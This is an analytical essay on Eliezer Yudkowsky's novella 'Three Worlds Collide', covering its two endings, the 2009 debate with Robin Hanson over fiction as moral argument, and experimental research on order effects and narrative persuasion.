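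Akon shares the fear of becoming someone else but cannot understand the suicides. He thinks death changes every part of a person into nothing, so it can hardly be the smaller change. He expects the surviving parents to regret the killings far more once they are closer to the Super Happy point of view, and to regret not eating the infants' bodies.

The alien ships, which used to look repulsive, arrive as shifting crystals that both humans and Babyeaters would find beautiful, because the Super Happy People have already begun to change themselves as they promised. The crowd does not panic, and the strong comfort the weak. A tendril with a door in it reaches Akon's balcony. He steps inside, pinches his arm hard to feel pain once more, and cries. In the last line, he lives happily ever after.

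### The True Ending

In the other version, the Confessor stuns Akon and gives orders. The Master of Fandom protests that Akon was sane. The Confessor agrees, but says that Akon was also an honest man who would have kept his word. He admits that he has betrayed his calling and is no longer a Confessor. The crew remind him that people his age may not hold power, and he answers that he is only stepping in front of a bullet. When the pilot asks whether they are going to save the human species, the others pause and then obey. Nobody defends the offer Akon had accepted minutes earlier.

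The ship returns to Huygens, and the crew immediately offer a contract on the prediction market, backed by nearly everything they own. They predict that the starline to Earth will close in three hours and 41 minutes, and that everyone left in the system will die within the next half hour. They also plead with people to fill every starship with children and leave. Traders have reason to take the warning seriously because the crew will lose their fortunes if it is false.

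The President of the Huygens Central Clearinghouse quickly works out that the crew intend to destroy the star, which would kill 15 billion people. She says there isn't time to evacuate even a tenth of the planet's children, but that with eight hours she could bring in ships from Earth and save everyone. Her own Confessor objects that any delay increases the risk to the whole species. The President replies that nobody knows how close the aliens are, and that the theory is untested, so the explosion might burn the planet without closing the starline. When she demands nine hours and threatens to destroy the ship, her Confessor stuns her.

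According to the narration, nobody could have called her thinking sane. This is unconvincing, because she has raised two serious doubts and asked for a little more time to save billions of lives. One reader thought people in authority gave in too easily, and the President in particular had done little to deserve being stunned.

She also never learns that the aliens had offered a life free of pain, and the people of Huygens die without knowing that this was the alternative. When she asks whether the aliens intend to wipe out humanity, the pilot tells her only that their values are incompatible with human ones and that they are skilled with biotechnology.

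The ship's engine speeds up fusion in the star, which strengthens the force that caused the speedup, until the process sustains itself. As the starline fails, the pilot shouts a last message to the human species: "To live, and occasionally be unhappy!"

Some readers thought the crew had betrayed a partner that had dealt fairly with them. Akon had accepted the Super Happy People's offer partly because he saw the meeting as a Prisoner's Dilemma in which they had cooperated as well as they could. Psy-Kosh, who leaned towards the Normal Ending, considered this betrayal one drawback of the True Ending. Another commenter replied that this was not a real Prisoner's Dilemma, because humanity had shown by destroying Huygens that it preferred mutual betrayal to mutual cooperation. The commenter is right about the structure of the dilemma, but the crew made the choice, and most of humanity might have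 chosen differently.

### What the epilogue adds

The blast takes nine minutes to arrive. Ships full of children still drift near the starline, which they missed by a second because their crews had waited to load one more child. The officers joke about which assets will keep their value in a market that will end in nine minutes.

The former Confessor then tells them that when he was 17 he raped and murdered a girl, and enjoyed it. He wonders whether he has finally made up for it. The engineer, who comes from Huygens, points out that they have just killed 15 billion people. The Confessor compares this to the bombing of Hiroshima, saying that the man who released the bomb could not have cut 70,000 throats one by one, but that pressing a button is easy for someone who believes he is protecting his people. When the pilot asks whether he means they did the wrong thing, the Confessor says no, only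 that "right or wrong, the belief is all it takes."

This complicates the heroism of the previous chapter. The crew's certainty is no evidence that they were right, and the man who led them has a personal reason to want a great sacrifice. For centuries he has resented being only a victim for others to save, and now he says he feels better. One reader compared him to a supervillain and suspected that he enjoyed destroying Huygens as much as he enjoyed the murder.

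The engineer states the case against the Super Happy People most clearly. When he is in anguish, the Lady Sensory suggests that he ask the Confessor to stun him so that he never wakes up. He refuses, reasoning that if hurting is such a crime, then the Super Happy People are right. His refusal shows that a person can choose to feel grief that fits what has happened. But he is choosing for himself, and his example does not show that everyone else should keep their pain, or that billions should die to preserve it.

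### Is alteration worse than 15 billion deaths?

The True Ending makes sense only if altering all of humanity would be worse than killing everyone left at Huygens. Suppose that *P* humans are alive, that a proportion *s* would die if humanity accepted the offer, and that being altered is *a* times as bad as dying. If harms simply add up, destroying Huygens is the lesser evil when

*P* × [*s* + (1 − *s*) × *a*] > 15 billion.

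The story does not give *P*. A commenter noted that there could be 15 trillion humans. Alteration would then need to be only a thousandth as bad as death, even without any suicides. With 60 billion humans and no suicides, it would have to be more than a quarter as bad.

The suicides in the Normal Ending strengthen the case for the True Ending. If a quarter of humanity died, as a quarter of the crew did, accepting the offer would cause more deaths than destroying Huygens whenever *P* exceeded 60 billion, even if the alteration did no harm. But the crew do not know about these deaths when they act. The adults who kill themselves also choose their own deaths, whereas the crew choose for the people of Huygens.

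Tyrrell, who commented under both the novella and a later essay, rejected adding up the harms. He would have refused the alteration if it were offered as a gift, but could not see preferring 15 billion deaths to it. He thought the number of humans elsewhere would make no difference, because doing something bad to two people is less than twice as bad as doing it to one, and the total may approach a limit as the number grows. On this view, a slight harm to trillions might never outweigh the deaths at Huygens. Adding up the harms should also worry someone who counts every future generation, since with enough descendants the inequality would justify the killing even if *a* were tiny.

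The same reasoning applies to the President's request. Let *V* be the whole left-hand side of the inequality. If waiting for a full evacuation would save about 15 billion lives and raise the chance of the aliens getting through by *d*, the crew should wait when

*d* × *V* < 15 billion.

If the alteration were as bad as 150 billion deaths, the humans should accept up to ten extra percentage points of risk. Yudkowsky wrote in the comments that eight hours was enough to evacuate the planet, and that waiting eight days would make the aliens' arrival practically certain. He did not estimate the risk of waiting eight hours.

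Readers also doubted that the explosion would protect humanity for long. One expected the Super Happy People, who expand quickly, to find another route. Yudkowsky answered that this was very unlikely, because starlines connect places that are unrelated in ordinary space and no colony's telescopes have ever found another colony's star. When someone suggested that the calculation should depend mainly on how fast each species was growing, he said he had considered writing a conversation about this but decided against it.

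Tyrrell made a more general complaint in a comment on *(Moral) Truth in Fiction?*, which Yudkowsky published three days after the epilogue. He asked why escaping the Super Happy People was worth 15 billion lives but not worth destroying Earth's sun, which would have scattered the human colonies so that no single enemy could reach them all. He found no argument in the story or in Yudkowsky's earlier posts that alteration was harmful enough to justify the first sacrifice but not the second, and he was not sure that Yudkowsky meant to defend the choice.

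Yudkowsky says in his essay that he took great care to set out his explicit arguments before publishing the novella, but those arguments do not supply the missing comparison. *Value is Fragile* allows that some losses would leave most of value intact, so a reader still needs a reason to think that losing pain, embarrassment and romantic trouble is not one of them. HughRistik agreed with Tyrrell that the alteration did not seem bad enough to justify the killing. He thought this ambiguity was great in a story, but not if Yudkowsky wanted to convey a clear moral.

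### How Yudkowsky wrote the two endings

All The Tropes says that preferring the Normal Ending is one of the most common reactions to the novella, and concludes that the plot undermines its author's message. The claim about reactions is an impression, since nobody counted readers, but many of the comments fit it.

Yudkowsky said he had gone to considerable length to present the Super Happy People's argument in the best possible light, because a story needs a reasonable opponent. One commenter accepted that he had done this for the argument but not for the Normal Ending, which they called a "pretty dull overview" of how horrible everyone thought the future would be. They thought the True Ending had clever manoeuvres on the prediction markets and revealed more about the characters, and they took the Normal Ending as a blatant signal that its future was the one to reject.

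The difference in length supports the complaint. LessWrong estimates a reading time of three minutes for the Normal Ending and 14 for the True Ending and epilogue together. The Normal Ending is moving, and Akon's farewell to pain may be the saddest scene in the novella, but the story stops just as the new life begins. HughRistik wanted a second part that showed why the alteration was so bad. Such a scene could show whether the altered humans still loved particular people or made anything new. Their own approval would count for less, because the Super Happy People would have changed the humans' standards.

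## The 2009 dispute over fiction as moral argument

An anonymous reader finished *Three Worlds Collide* agreeing with Yudkowsky more than before, and worried about it. The reader suspected that the change was a sign of "manipulation and not of rationality", and said that philosophy presented as fiction seems to affect people strongly even when the fiction isn't very good, as with Ayn Rand's novels. Yudkowsky quoted the comment at the start of *(Moral) Truth in Fiction?*, his defence of the novella.

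The novella moved readers in different directions. One of the first commenters on the defence had already preferred the Super Happy ending, and said the story had nudged them further towards it. But the anonymous reader worried about how the change had come about, and Robin Hanson gave reasons for sharing that worry.

### Hanson's case for explicit argument

Hanson commented on the epilogue on 6 February. He began with a compliment, that Yudkowsky should seriously consider writing more fiction, and then doubted that this fiction helped anyone overcome bias. His argument has four steps:

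1. People's moral beliefs are inconsistent, and people are reluctant to admit it.
2. Which dilemmas they consider, and in what order, can therefore change what they believe, especially if the writer is good.
3. Yudkowsky presumably chose his dilemmas to move readers towards the moral beliefs he prefers.
4. Other authors do the same for their own beliefs, and nothing about the method shows that Yudkowsky's are better.

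Hanson said that if he was going to read something that might change his morals, he would rather read philosophers and other academics who argue openly. A page of quotations titled *Eliezer Yudkowsky* includes the end of the comment, where Hanson puts "argument" in quotation marks when he applies it to fiction.

The order in which readers of "Three Worlds Collide" meet the aliens could affect their moral judgments. The Babyeaters come first, and many readers will have agreed that outsiders may overrule parents to save children before the Lady 3rd applies that principle to humans. If the Super Happy People had come first, readers might have settled on a rule against altering other species and then felt bound by it when they met the Babyeaters. The order Yudkowsky chose strengthens the case of the Super Happy People, whom he wanted humanity to escape, so he did not arrange everything in his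 own favour.

Hanson's point can be put in terms of probability. Let *M* be the event that a story moves a reader towards its author's view. Let *R* mean that the view is right, in the sense that the reader would accept it after full reflection, and *W* that it is wrong. The reader's change of mind is evidence for the view only to the extent that

*P*(*M* | *R*) / *P*(*M* | *W*)

is greater than 1. If a skilled writer can move people towards right and wrong views equally well, the ratio is 1 and the reader has learned nothing about which view is right.

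Yudkowsky first pointed to the explicit arguments he had already published and to the strong case he had given the Super Happy People, which he compared to having Frodo confront the Dark Lord Sauron and not a cockroach. Hanson replied that readers shouldn't lower their guard against "sneaky persuasion" because an author has argued more openly somewhere else. He was right, because the earlier posts don't need the story's help if they are convincing, and a careful reader should distrust any persuasion the story adds if they aren't. Yudkowsky's point about the Super Happy People is better. An author who gives the opposing side a strong case risks readers joining that side, and some did.

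### Propaganda and plain style

In the comments, Hanson said the issue was whether typical readers could trust Yudkowsky's judgement that a story would inform people, when so many authors write similar stories as propaganda. He referred to his new post, *Against Propaganda*, which sorts the ways a text can change someone's beliefs into four categories: information, which brings beliefs closer to how the world is; persuasion, which brings them closer to what the author wants people to believe; random changes; and everything else.

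Coaches, preachers and inspirational speakers use emotional language, vivid images and engaging stories. Engineers and accountants who write for experts, some of whom may be hostile, write drily, state their methods and address opposing views. Hanson thought the dry style was partly a signal. A story might help an honest author convey information, but readers often can't tell honest authors from dishonest ones, so honest authors give up stories to show that they are honest. Hanson said he avoided emotion, stories and even eloquence himself, though he didn't claim this was the only reasonable way to write.

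A commenter objected that Hanson knew far more about Yudkowsky than style could reveal and should not hold a missing signal against him. Hanson answered that he wasn't discussing what he could infer from all of Yudkowsky's writing. Another commenter recommended a book on prose whose authors think that plain style only disguises its assertions and that apparent clarity is always a kind of illusion. If they are right, a dry style can also hide persuasion, for example when the writer chooses what to leave out.

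Yudkowsky took up this possibility the next day. In *Informers and Persuaders* (2009), he imagined academics who do not care about status. The Persuaders among them want to win converts to a theory, and the Informers want only to help people see and weigh the evidence. He argued that Informers would write less formally than real academics, because formality is "a very easy disguise to wear". They would even tell small stories. An ordinary paper might report that subjects received a drug called Progenitorivox. An Informer would write that James came to the lab every Wednesday at two and grimaced as he swallowed two yellow pills, while the researcher watched. Only the second version shows that someone supervised the doses.

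Hanson complained that Yudkowsky had avoided analysing a real equilibrium, in which people respond to each other's strategies. This is fair, because once readers trusted stories about James, Persuaders would write them too. The example also does little to defend the novella, because James's visits would be events that happened in the study, whereas nobody has ever observed a Babyeater. Yudkowsky treated moral arguments as a separate problem, in which both kinds of writer use facts that arouse emotion. He said the question there is whether the writer collects those facts evenhandedly.

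### Experience and sympathy

Yudkowsky's main defence was that fiction can communicate things that a list of claims cannot. He remembered a book that said nonfiction communicates knowledge and fiction communicates experience, and he gave an example from one of his own stories. A teacher called Jeffreyssai, firing questions at his student Brennan, asks how long he has to dodge a thrown knife. Brennan says very little time, and Jeffreyssai corrects this to less than a second. He then asks how long Brennan has to decide which of two attackers is more dangerous, and Brennan says less than a second. When Jeffreyssai asks how long it takes him to change his mind after a new argument shows that his theory is flawed, Brennan gives the same answer. Jeffreyssai shouts that this is wrong and that Brennan said it only because it fitted the pattern.

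Readers who were also completing the pattern made the same mistake as Brennan, which gave them practice that a bare warning against the habit would not have. Readers also know whether they made that mistake, whereas someone who comes to favour destroying Huygens has no similar way to check whether they have gone wrong.

A commenter accepted that conveying experience might require narrative but denied that it required fiction, since writers have plenty of real problems and dramas to draw on. This is a good objection to some moral fiction. Frederick Douglass published an account of his own enslavement in 1845, seven years before Harriet Beecher Stowe's antislavery novel *Uncle Tom's Cabin*. But nobody has written a memoir of meeting a species with an alien morality, so anyone who wants to know how that would feel has to invent the experience.

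Yudkowsky's own example was *Uncle Tom's Cabin*, which he called a valid argument against slavery as well as an influential one. In his view, humans judge slavery partly through their capacity to hurt when they see others hurt. Beings without that capacity would have a different morality and would, in effect, be asking a different question when they asked what they should do. When Stowe makes readers feel what it is like when an owner separates a mother from her child, she engages the capacity they use to answer the moral question, and some people might never turn against slavery in any other way.

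He added that if enslaved people had lacked inner experience, the novel would have misled everyone it moved. Sympathy is therefore a good guide only if certain facts hold, and describing those facts in a novel does not establish them.

He had put this in terms of mirror neurons, brain cells that respond both when an animal acts and when it sees another do the same. A reader pointed out that neuroscientists doubted whether these cells explain how humans understand one another. Someone suggested reading "mirror neurons" as shorthand for whatever makes people empathise, and the argument doesn't require anything more specific.

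A commenter called billswift raised a harder problem when he asked whether the people who accepted slavery for thousands of years, which was nearly everyone, were all unable to sympathise. Yudkowsky answered that sympathy has an off switch and that it might take some abstract argument to turn it back on. This is plausible, but it weakens his case for stories. If people can feel for their families and nothing for their slaves, they need more than sympathy to know who deserves it.

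Hanson doubted that the novel had converted many slaveholders. He expected that well-written and recommended antislavery fiction mostly showed readers which way fashionable opinion was moving. Yudkowsky insisted that the book had made a historical difference. They were partly talking about different things, because a novel can give people a good reason that they ignore, or persuade them without giving any reason.

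### The sweatshop novel

The blogger Scott Alexander, writing as Yvain, denied that *Uncle Tom's Cabin* was a valid argument. He said that nobody can reason from "I sympathise with someone who suffers because of this policy" to "this policy is immoral and must stop". To show why, he imagined a novel that could be as moving as Stowe's, about a girl taken from a carefree childhood to work in a sweatshop. Greedy bosses abuse her, and she dies of injuries that they found too expensive to prevent.

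The novel would still not settle whether to ban sweatshops. The arguments for sweatshops may be harder to turn into a novel, less popular with novelists, or absent from this one. A ban might leave such girls with better or worse work. The same book could exist and make readers cry in either case, so the ratio in Hanson's argument would be close to 1. Yvain compared the novel's readers to a man who cites one terrible snowstorm as evidence against global warming.

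Yvain later distinguished two meanings of "valid". In the strict sense, an argument is valid if its premises prove its conclusion, but a novel has no stated premises. In ordinary talk, a valid argument is just a good point. In this sense, "slaves suffer" is a valid argument against slavery, but "slavery increases cotton production" is also a valid argument for it. Someone still has to weigh the two, and he feared that a novel can make one point so vivid that readers can no longer weigh it against anything else.

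Stowe's readers could safely stop at her one good point because nothing in slavery's favor comes close to outweighing it. But that is a fact about slavery, and they could not have learned it from how strongly they felt. Readers of "Three Worlds Collide" are in a harder position. The screams of the Babyeater children are an excellent reason to think that something terrible is happening, but they don't show whether humans should invade, rewrite the aliens' genes or let the Super Happy People do it.

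Yudkowsky knew that a vivid case can mislead. His example was the question of whether it is worse to torture one person or to put a speck of dust in the eye of each of 3^^^3 people. The number 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents, 3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3 and so on, with about 7.6 trillion 3s. On a mailing list, Stuart Armstrong had argued against torture with a short story about the victim. Yudkowsky replied that the proper answer would be 3^^^3 stories about dust specks. He tried to send a message that repeated "DUST SPECK" for about a thousand lines, but the software blocked it.

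He concluded from such cases that people should picture a situation as concretely as they can, because morality starts from preferences about particular situations. They should correct the picture with abstract reasoning only where they know specifically how it goes wrong. A reader's picture of the destruction of Huygens needs such a correction, because the epilogue shows a grieving engineer and some ships full of children, and no author could show 15 billion deaths in the same detail.

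### Vladimir Nesov on what readers already know

Vladimir Nesov, another regular commenter, thought it was a mistake to ask what fiction proves, because a story directs attention to a particular subject and readers then settle their own questions from evidence they already have. He compared a story to a mathematical proof, which adds no information about the world but can show people something they had not realised.

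Yvain agreed with most of this but not with the comparison. People can find a mistake in a proof, but he could not see on what grounds anyone would call a novel invalid. Nesov then dropped the word "argument" and called fiction "a theme for musing on your own questions". On this view, a thoughtful story can be worth reading even if the reader is sure its author is wrong.

This gives the anonymous reader a way to check for manipulation. Anyone whose views have changed can try to state what the story made them notice in a plain sentence, and ask whether that sentence alone would have persuaded them. A reader might realise, for instance, that they had always assumed adults may consent to pain on children's behalf. That is a reason, and it holds outside the story. A reader left with only a feeling that the pilot was magnificent should discount the change.

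The author still directs readers' attention, as effectively in the sweatshop novel as in any other. Nesov admitted that the usual biases affect readers of fiction and that an author can exploit them with more control than real life allows. He thought this control was limited, because an author decides everything that happens in a story but cannot reliably predict what readers will make of it. The reactions to the two endings support his view.

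### Whether false claims are harder to dramatise

Yudkowsky also argued that abstract argument is easier to abuse than fiction. Anyone can write "Slavery is good for the slave", but it is harder to write a believable story in which slavery benefits the slave, because readers are more likely to notice what doesn't follow. Similarly, people may accept in the abstract that non-Catholics go to hell, but they will find it harder to accept after reading about devils pouring molten lead down the throat of a decent Protestant who died trying to save a child. A commenter had seen the same thing in debates about why God permits evil, where believers preferred to keep extreme suffering as abstract as possible.

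If this is right, false moral views are harder to dramatise than true ones, and the ratio in Hanson's argument rises above 1. The history of Yudkowsky's own example, *Uncle Tom's Cabin*, gives reason for doubt. Within months of its publication, Mary Eastman published *Aunt Phillis's Cabin* (1852), a novel about contented slaves and kindly owners, and it sold well. Readers test a story against what they think they know, so a reader who already believed in kindly owners would find little to object to. Yudkowsky said much the same about Rand's *Atlas Shrugged*, where noble heroes hold her beliefs and contemptible villains hold the opposite ones. He thought such books work on people who are predisposed to hear the message.

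He connected the advantage of fiction with near mode, which is thinking about something as concrete and close at hand. He wrote that stories might not put people fully in near mode, but they bring people closer to it than abstract argument does. Yvain thought this was the most useful idea in the post. Hanson replied that he had already warned against it in *Beware Detached Detail*.

Hanson's warning starts from the idea that near thoughts guide most everyday actions, while far thoughts do more to make us look good. Anyone who wants to predict a person's behavior should therefore pay attention to that person's near thoughts. This gives people an incentive to have near thoughts that look admirable but require no sacrifice, and films provide them. Someone watching a film about slavery can feel, in rich detail, that they would have risked their life to free the slaves, though nothing in their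 daily life will test this. Hanson called such detail detached. Vividly imagining a ten-foot devil tempting you in a red desert also involves detached detail, whereas looking both ways at a real street corner involves attached detail.

He applied the warning to his favourite kind of case in *Near Far In Science Fiction*. Readers process the characters' daily lives more in near mode, so writers have to make those realistic. Readers process the grand course of history mostly in far mode and don't look closely at whether it is plausible. A reader of the novella may therefore believe in Akon's exhaustion and, as a result, accept the claim that closing one starline would keep humanity safe.

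Hanson's account of why minds work this way is speculative, but his distinction is useful without it. Readers have experienced some of what the Super Happy People want to abolish, such as embarrassment and heartbreak, and can ask themselves what they would lose without it. But no reader has had to decide whether to blow up a star, so the confidence a reader feels at that point in the story comes mostly from the storytelling.

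### Generalizing from fictional evidence

Yudkowsky had warned against treating stories as evidence before Hanson criticised his. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), he complained that people brought up *The Terminator* or *The Matrix* when he mentioned advanced AI. He said they reasoned as though they had watched the films' events take place on some planet much like Earth, even though they did not believe the events had happened.

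This goes wrong partly because a story has to be specific. A forecaster can say that an outcome has a 30% chance, but a novelist has to decide whether it happens. Each added detail makes the plot feel more real but makes the whole sequence less likely. If a plot depends on ten independent events, each with a probability of 0.8, the chance of all ten occurring is 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 11%.

He repeated the worry in *(Moral) Truth in Fiction?*. Even when nobody abuses it, he wrote, a story can bypass some readers' judgement and be "poured directly into the brains" of those readers. Warning them about the fallacy doesn't stop them from committing it. A commenter suggested giving people a story whose moral is that one shouldn't generalise from stories, since those most prone to the error would take the moral most to heart.

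Yudkowsky concluded that he was ambivalent about longer fiction on the future and its consequences, but comfortable with fiction that makes shorter philosophical points. *Three Worlds Collide* is a novella about a future he had called impossible, so he was clearly not offering it as a forecast. But its moral questions depend on invented facts, such as how much of a person would remain after the alteration and how many people would rather die. A reader who concludes that humans could not bear to lose their pain may be generalising from suicides that Yudkowsky made up.

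### Stories as thought experiments

The academic philosophy that Hanson preferred is also full of invented stories. In *A Defense of Abortion* (1971), Judith Jarvis Thomson asked readers to imagine waking up attached to a famous violinist who will die unless he can use their kidneys for nine months. The case is less realistic than most novels, and Thomson chose it to support her view, so Hanson's worry about the choice and order of dilemmas applies to her too.

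Her method has two safeguards, however. She states what the case is supposed to show, so a critic can argue that it doesn't. The case is also short enough for anyone to change one detail, such as making the violinist need only an hour, and see whether their judgement changes. Jiro did this to "Failed Utopia #4-2" when he removed the made-to-order partners and kept the coercion. It is much harder to do with the choice at Huygens, which combines the number of deaths, the chance that the aliens are close and the badness of the alteration.

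Tyrrell thought that precise arguments would have left less doubt about what Yudkowsky meant readers to conclude. He also saw a risk that the story would count against the reasoning it was meant to illustrate. If a method leads to killing 15 billion people, some readers will accept the killing, but others will reject the method because of it. Tyrrell did not think the method led to the killing, but a reader new to the method might take Yudkowsky's word that it did.

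The philosopher Noël Carroll defended longer stories in *The Wheel of Virtue* (2002). He argued that works of literature can serve as thought experiments, and that they teach people by getting them to apply moral concepts they already have. This is close to Nesov's view, and it explains how a reader can learn from invented events. It also means that readers may need help seeing what they should notice. *Cracks in the glass*, a paper on fiction and moral learning, begins with someone who hopes to become a champion skier by watching champions. The champions go too fast, and the learner doesn't know which parts of their technique to look for, so it helps if an expert points them out, ideally with a video. The arguments in the comments on the novella gave readers some of this help.

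### Imaginative resistance and "The Sword of Good"

Philosophers use the term imaginative resistance for people's reluctance to accept a story's deviant morality, even when they accept fantastical elements such as dragons. Kendall Walton gave a well-known example in *Morals in Fiction and Fictional Morality* (1994), a story that states that a woman did right to kill her baby because it was a girl. Most readers will accept that she killed the baby, but not that she was right, and they conclude instead that the narrator's moral views are wrong.

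A commenter on *(Moral) Truth in Fiction?* described the same experience without using the term. The commenter wrote that we can imagine a world or a relationship but sometimes cannot imagine that it is morally justified, because we bring elaborate moral views of our own to the story. Tamar Gendler argued in *The Puzzle of Imaginative Resistance* (2000) that readers are mostly unwilling rather than unable to imagine this, because they suspect that the author wants them to apply the deviant view to the real world. If she is right, readers already exercise some of the caution that Hanson recommended.

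The Babyeaters provoke little of this resistance, because Yudkowsky asks readers to accept only that the aliens think eating children is good. In the passage about legalised rape, however, he invites readers to suppose that a society with such a law might be better than ours, and many balked.

Yudkowsky's fantasy story "The Sword of Good" (2009) is about how easily this resistance fails. Hirou, a reader of fantasy novels, finds himself in a magical world where he is the lost heir to a throne and owns the Sword of Good. In the opening scene, his companions signal that there are seven orcs around the corner, and he waves them on to attack without anyone asking what the orcs have done. By the end, Hirou starts to look at his own side's conduct and turns against it.

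The idea came from a conversation with Hanson and the philosopher Nick Bostrom about what Yudkowsky called "suspension of moral disbelief". His example was the Passover meal of his childhood, where his family spilled drops of wine in sorrow for the plagues on Egypt, but nobody said it was wrong to kill innocent firstborn children for what an unelected Pharaoh did. He thought authors could prevent such objections even more easily, because they create the whole society around the hero. If no character objects to a genocide, readers won't notice that the heroes have committed one.

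This is an overstatement, since some readers do notice. One commenter quoted an essay by the novelist David Brin that reimagines Tolkien's Sauron as a rebel against an ancient feudal order. Still, Hanson had reason to worry about hidden persuasion. Readers resist when a narrator states outright that a killing was right, as in Walton's example, but they are much less alert when the story treats the killing as normal.

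"The Sword of Good" is also a good example of what Yudkowsky had said fiction could do. Readers who gave no thought to the orcs' deaths discover, like Brennan, that they have made the mistake themselves. If they read in an essay that people overlook such things, they would probably assume it was about other people.

Comments below the story suggested that many people have a narrow view of who counts morally. A philosophy teaching assistant reported that one student would be fine with barbecuing Yoda because he isn't human. Another commenter remembered readers who hadn't minded what the Babyeaters did, since the children weren't human either. Someone else asked Yudkowsky to put his note about the Passover meal at the end of the story, saying that otherwise many people would think of it only as a neat story.

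## Experiments on whether stories change moral views

Hanson objected to the novella partly because he thought that the order in which people consider dilemmas can change their moral beliefs, and that a skilled writer can move readers towards almost any view. Researchers have tested versions of both claims, using shorter and simpler material than Yudkowsky's. The results support his claim about order, even for the academic philosophers he preferred to read. They also show that stories persuade people, though perhaps not much more than plain messages do.

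### Order effects among philosophers

In the trolley problem, a runaway vehicle will kill five people unless a bystander sacrifices another person. In the Switch version, the bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the Push version, the bystander can stop it by pushing a hiker with a heavy backpack into its path. People usually judge pushing to be worse.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave pairs of such cases to professional philosophers and two comparison groups, and varied which case came first. They also tested pairs about moral luck, such as drunk driving that does or does not happen to kill someone, and pairs that contrast causing harm with allowing it. Order shifted the philosophers' judgments about as much as the other groups'.

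The two researchers then looked for anything that might protect people from the effect. For *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), they recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They also added a Drop version, in which a lever drops the victim into the vehicle's path. Participants rated the sacrifice from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). In the table, *d* is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual answers vary.

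| Case | Average rating when it came first | Average rating when it came second | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 | 0.62 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 | 0.31 |
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 | 0.18 |

People who had just considered Push or Drop judged Switch a full point more harshly. The share of people who gave Switch and Push the same rating was 24% when Switch came first and 45% when Push came first.

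Half of the participants had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering and were told to think about arguments on both sides and about other versions of the case. They took roughly twice as long as the rest, but Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no sign that the order of the cases affected them less. Knowing the trolley problem already, having a stable opinion about it or claiming expertise didn't reduce the effect either. Among professors who specialised in ethics, the share who rated both cases the same rose from 26% when Switch came first to 56% when it came second. Among the other philosophers it rose from 42% to 52%, though the larger rise among the specialists could be due to chance.

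This weakens Hanson's case for reading philosophers instead. An explicit argument still has an advantage, because readers can see its premises and try the cases in a different order. But those premises often include judgments about cases, and a philosopher's judgment may depend on which case came to mind first.

The evidence about general principles is less consistent. The doctrine of double effect holds that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than harming them as a side effect. In the 2012 study, 62% of philosophers endorsed it after seeing the cases in one order, and 46% endorsed it after seeing them in the other. In the 2015 study the figures were 59% and 62%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The order of the cases clearly changes what people think about a particular sacrifice, but it may not change their principles.

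Kauppinen's *Who's Afraid of Trolleys?* defends the usual methods of ethics against sceptics who cite such results. The experiments test something narrower than a philosopher's considered view, since participants who weren't told to reflect typically spent less than a minute on each case. An order effect also doesn't show which answer is right. Someone who judges Switch more harshly after Push may have noticed a real similarity between the two cases, or may only want to look consistent.

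Judgments of Switch, the case people judged least harshly, shifted the most, moving closer to their judgments of the worse case. Something similar could happen in "Three Worlds Collide", where readers judge the Babyeaters before they meet the Super Happy People. But a week of chapters and arguments is very different from two short paragraphs, so the trolley experiments can't show how large the effect would be.

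### Details that change the verdict

A story also adds details that a bare dilemma leaves out. De Cruz, De Smedt and Schwitzgebel (2020), in *Introductory Dispute Concerning Science Fiction*, cite an experiment that named the person who might die. Political liberals were more willing to sacrifice "Chip Ellsworth III" than "Tyrone Payton", and conservatives showed the reverse. The names presumably suggested race and class, which neither group would have given as a reason. A novelist makes hundreds of such choices, and few readers could say which ones affected their judgment.

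De Smedt and De Cruz (2015), in *The epistemic value of speculative fiction*, draw a more favourable conclusion from the order effects. They suggest that sensitivity to context may be philosophically relevant, so philosophers should add realistic detail to their cases and see what changes. One of their examples, an episode of the television series *Battlestar Galactica*, closely resembles the choice at Huygens. The last human survivors suspect that a passenger ship is leading their enemies to them. They destroy it with 1,345 people aboard, and the president keeps a piece of paper on her desk with the ship's name written on it. The pursuit ends, and 47,973 people survive.

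The episode conveys the weight of such a decision better than a trolley case does. But the scriptwriters decided that destroying the ship would work, just as Yudkowsky decided that the starline would close. If a viewer comes away more willing to trust leaders in an emergency, that is partly because of an invented outcome.

### How much stories persuade

Narrative persuasion, a change in beliefs or attitudes caused by a story, is now a large research field. *Charting the Empirical Terrain of Narrative Persuasion* (Sun, Li and Wang, 2025) covers 17 meta-analyses (studies that combine the results of earlier ones) published between 1997 and 2023. *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) is a newer meta-analysis of 77 randomised comparisons with 24,380 participants. Its stories were films, television series, radio dramas and podcasts.

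Audiences moved towards the story's message by an average of 0.236 standard deviations more than people who got no message or an unrelated one (95% confidence interval 0.139 to 0.332). If attitudes follow a bell curve, this would take someone from the middle of the comparison group to about its 59th percentile. The effect was 0.322 in laboratory experiments and 0.112 in field experiments, where the confidence interval included zero. It was slightly smaller after a delay than immediately after the story, and studies that followed the same people over time almost always found that it faded.

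These figures make it plausible that a novella could shift some readers' views. They don't show how far "Three Worlds Collide" did, because Rahmani and colleagues left out written stories. The researchers also note that experiments offer few examples of stories changing people's values broadly. Attitudes usually change on the specific issue in the story. So "Three Worlds Collide" might change what someone thinks of the Super Happy People's offer without making them any more likely to accept that human values are fragile.

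Hanson's main worry was that stories might work equally well for right and wrong views. The meta-analysis gives this some support, since its effect sizes measure movement towards a story's message, whatever the message is. The sample includes videos promoting vaccination, but also conspiracy-themed fiction and television that shows people drinking. The average effect was 0.233 for stories designed to teach or persuade and 0.241 for stories made mainly to entertain. But nobody sorted the messages into true and false. To test Hanson's claim directly, researchers would have to commission equally good stories on both sides of a question whose answer they knew.

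### Stories compared with plain messages

A story can have more effect than no message but no more than a non-narrative message. In the 14 comparisons Rahmani and colleagues could make between stories and other messages with equivalent content, the stories' effect was 0.231 standard deviations larger. The confidence interval ran from −0.133 to 0.595, so the true advantage could be substantial or nonexistent.

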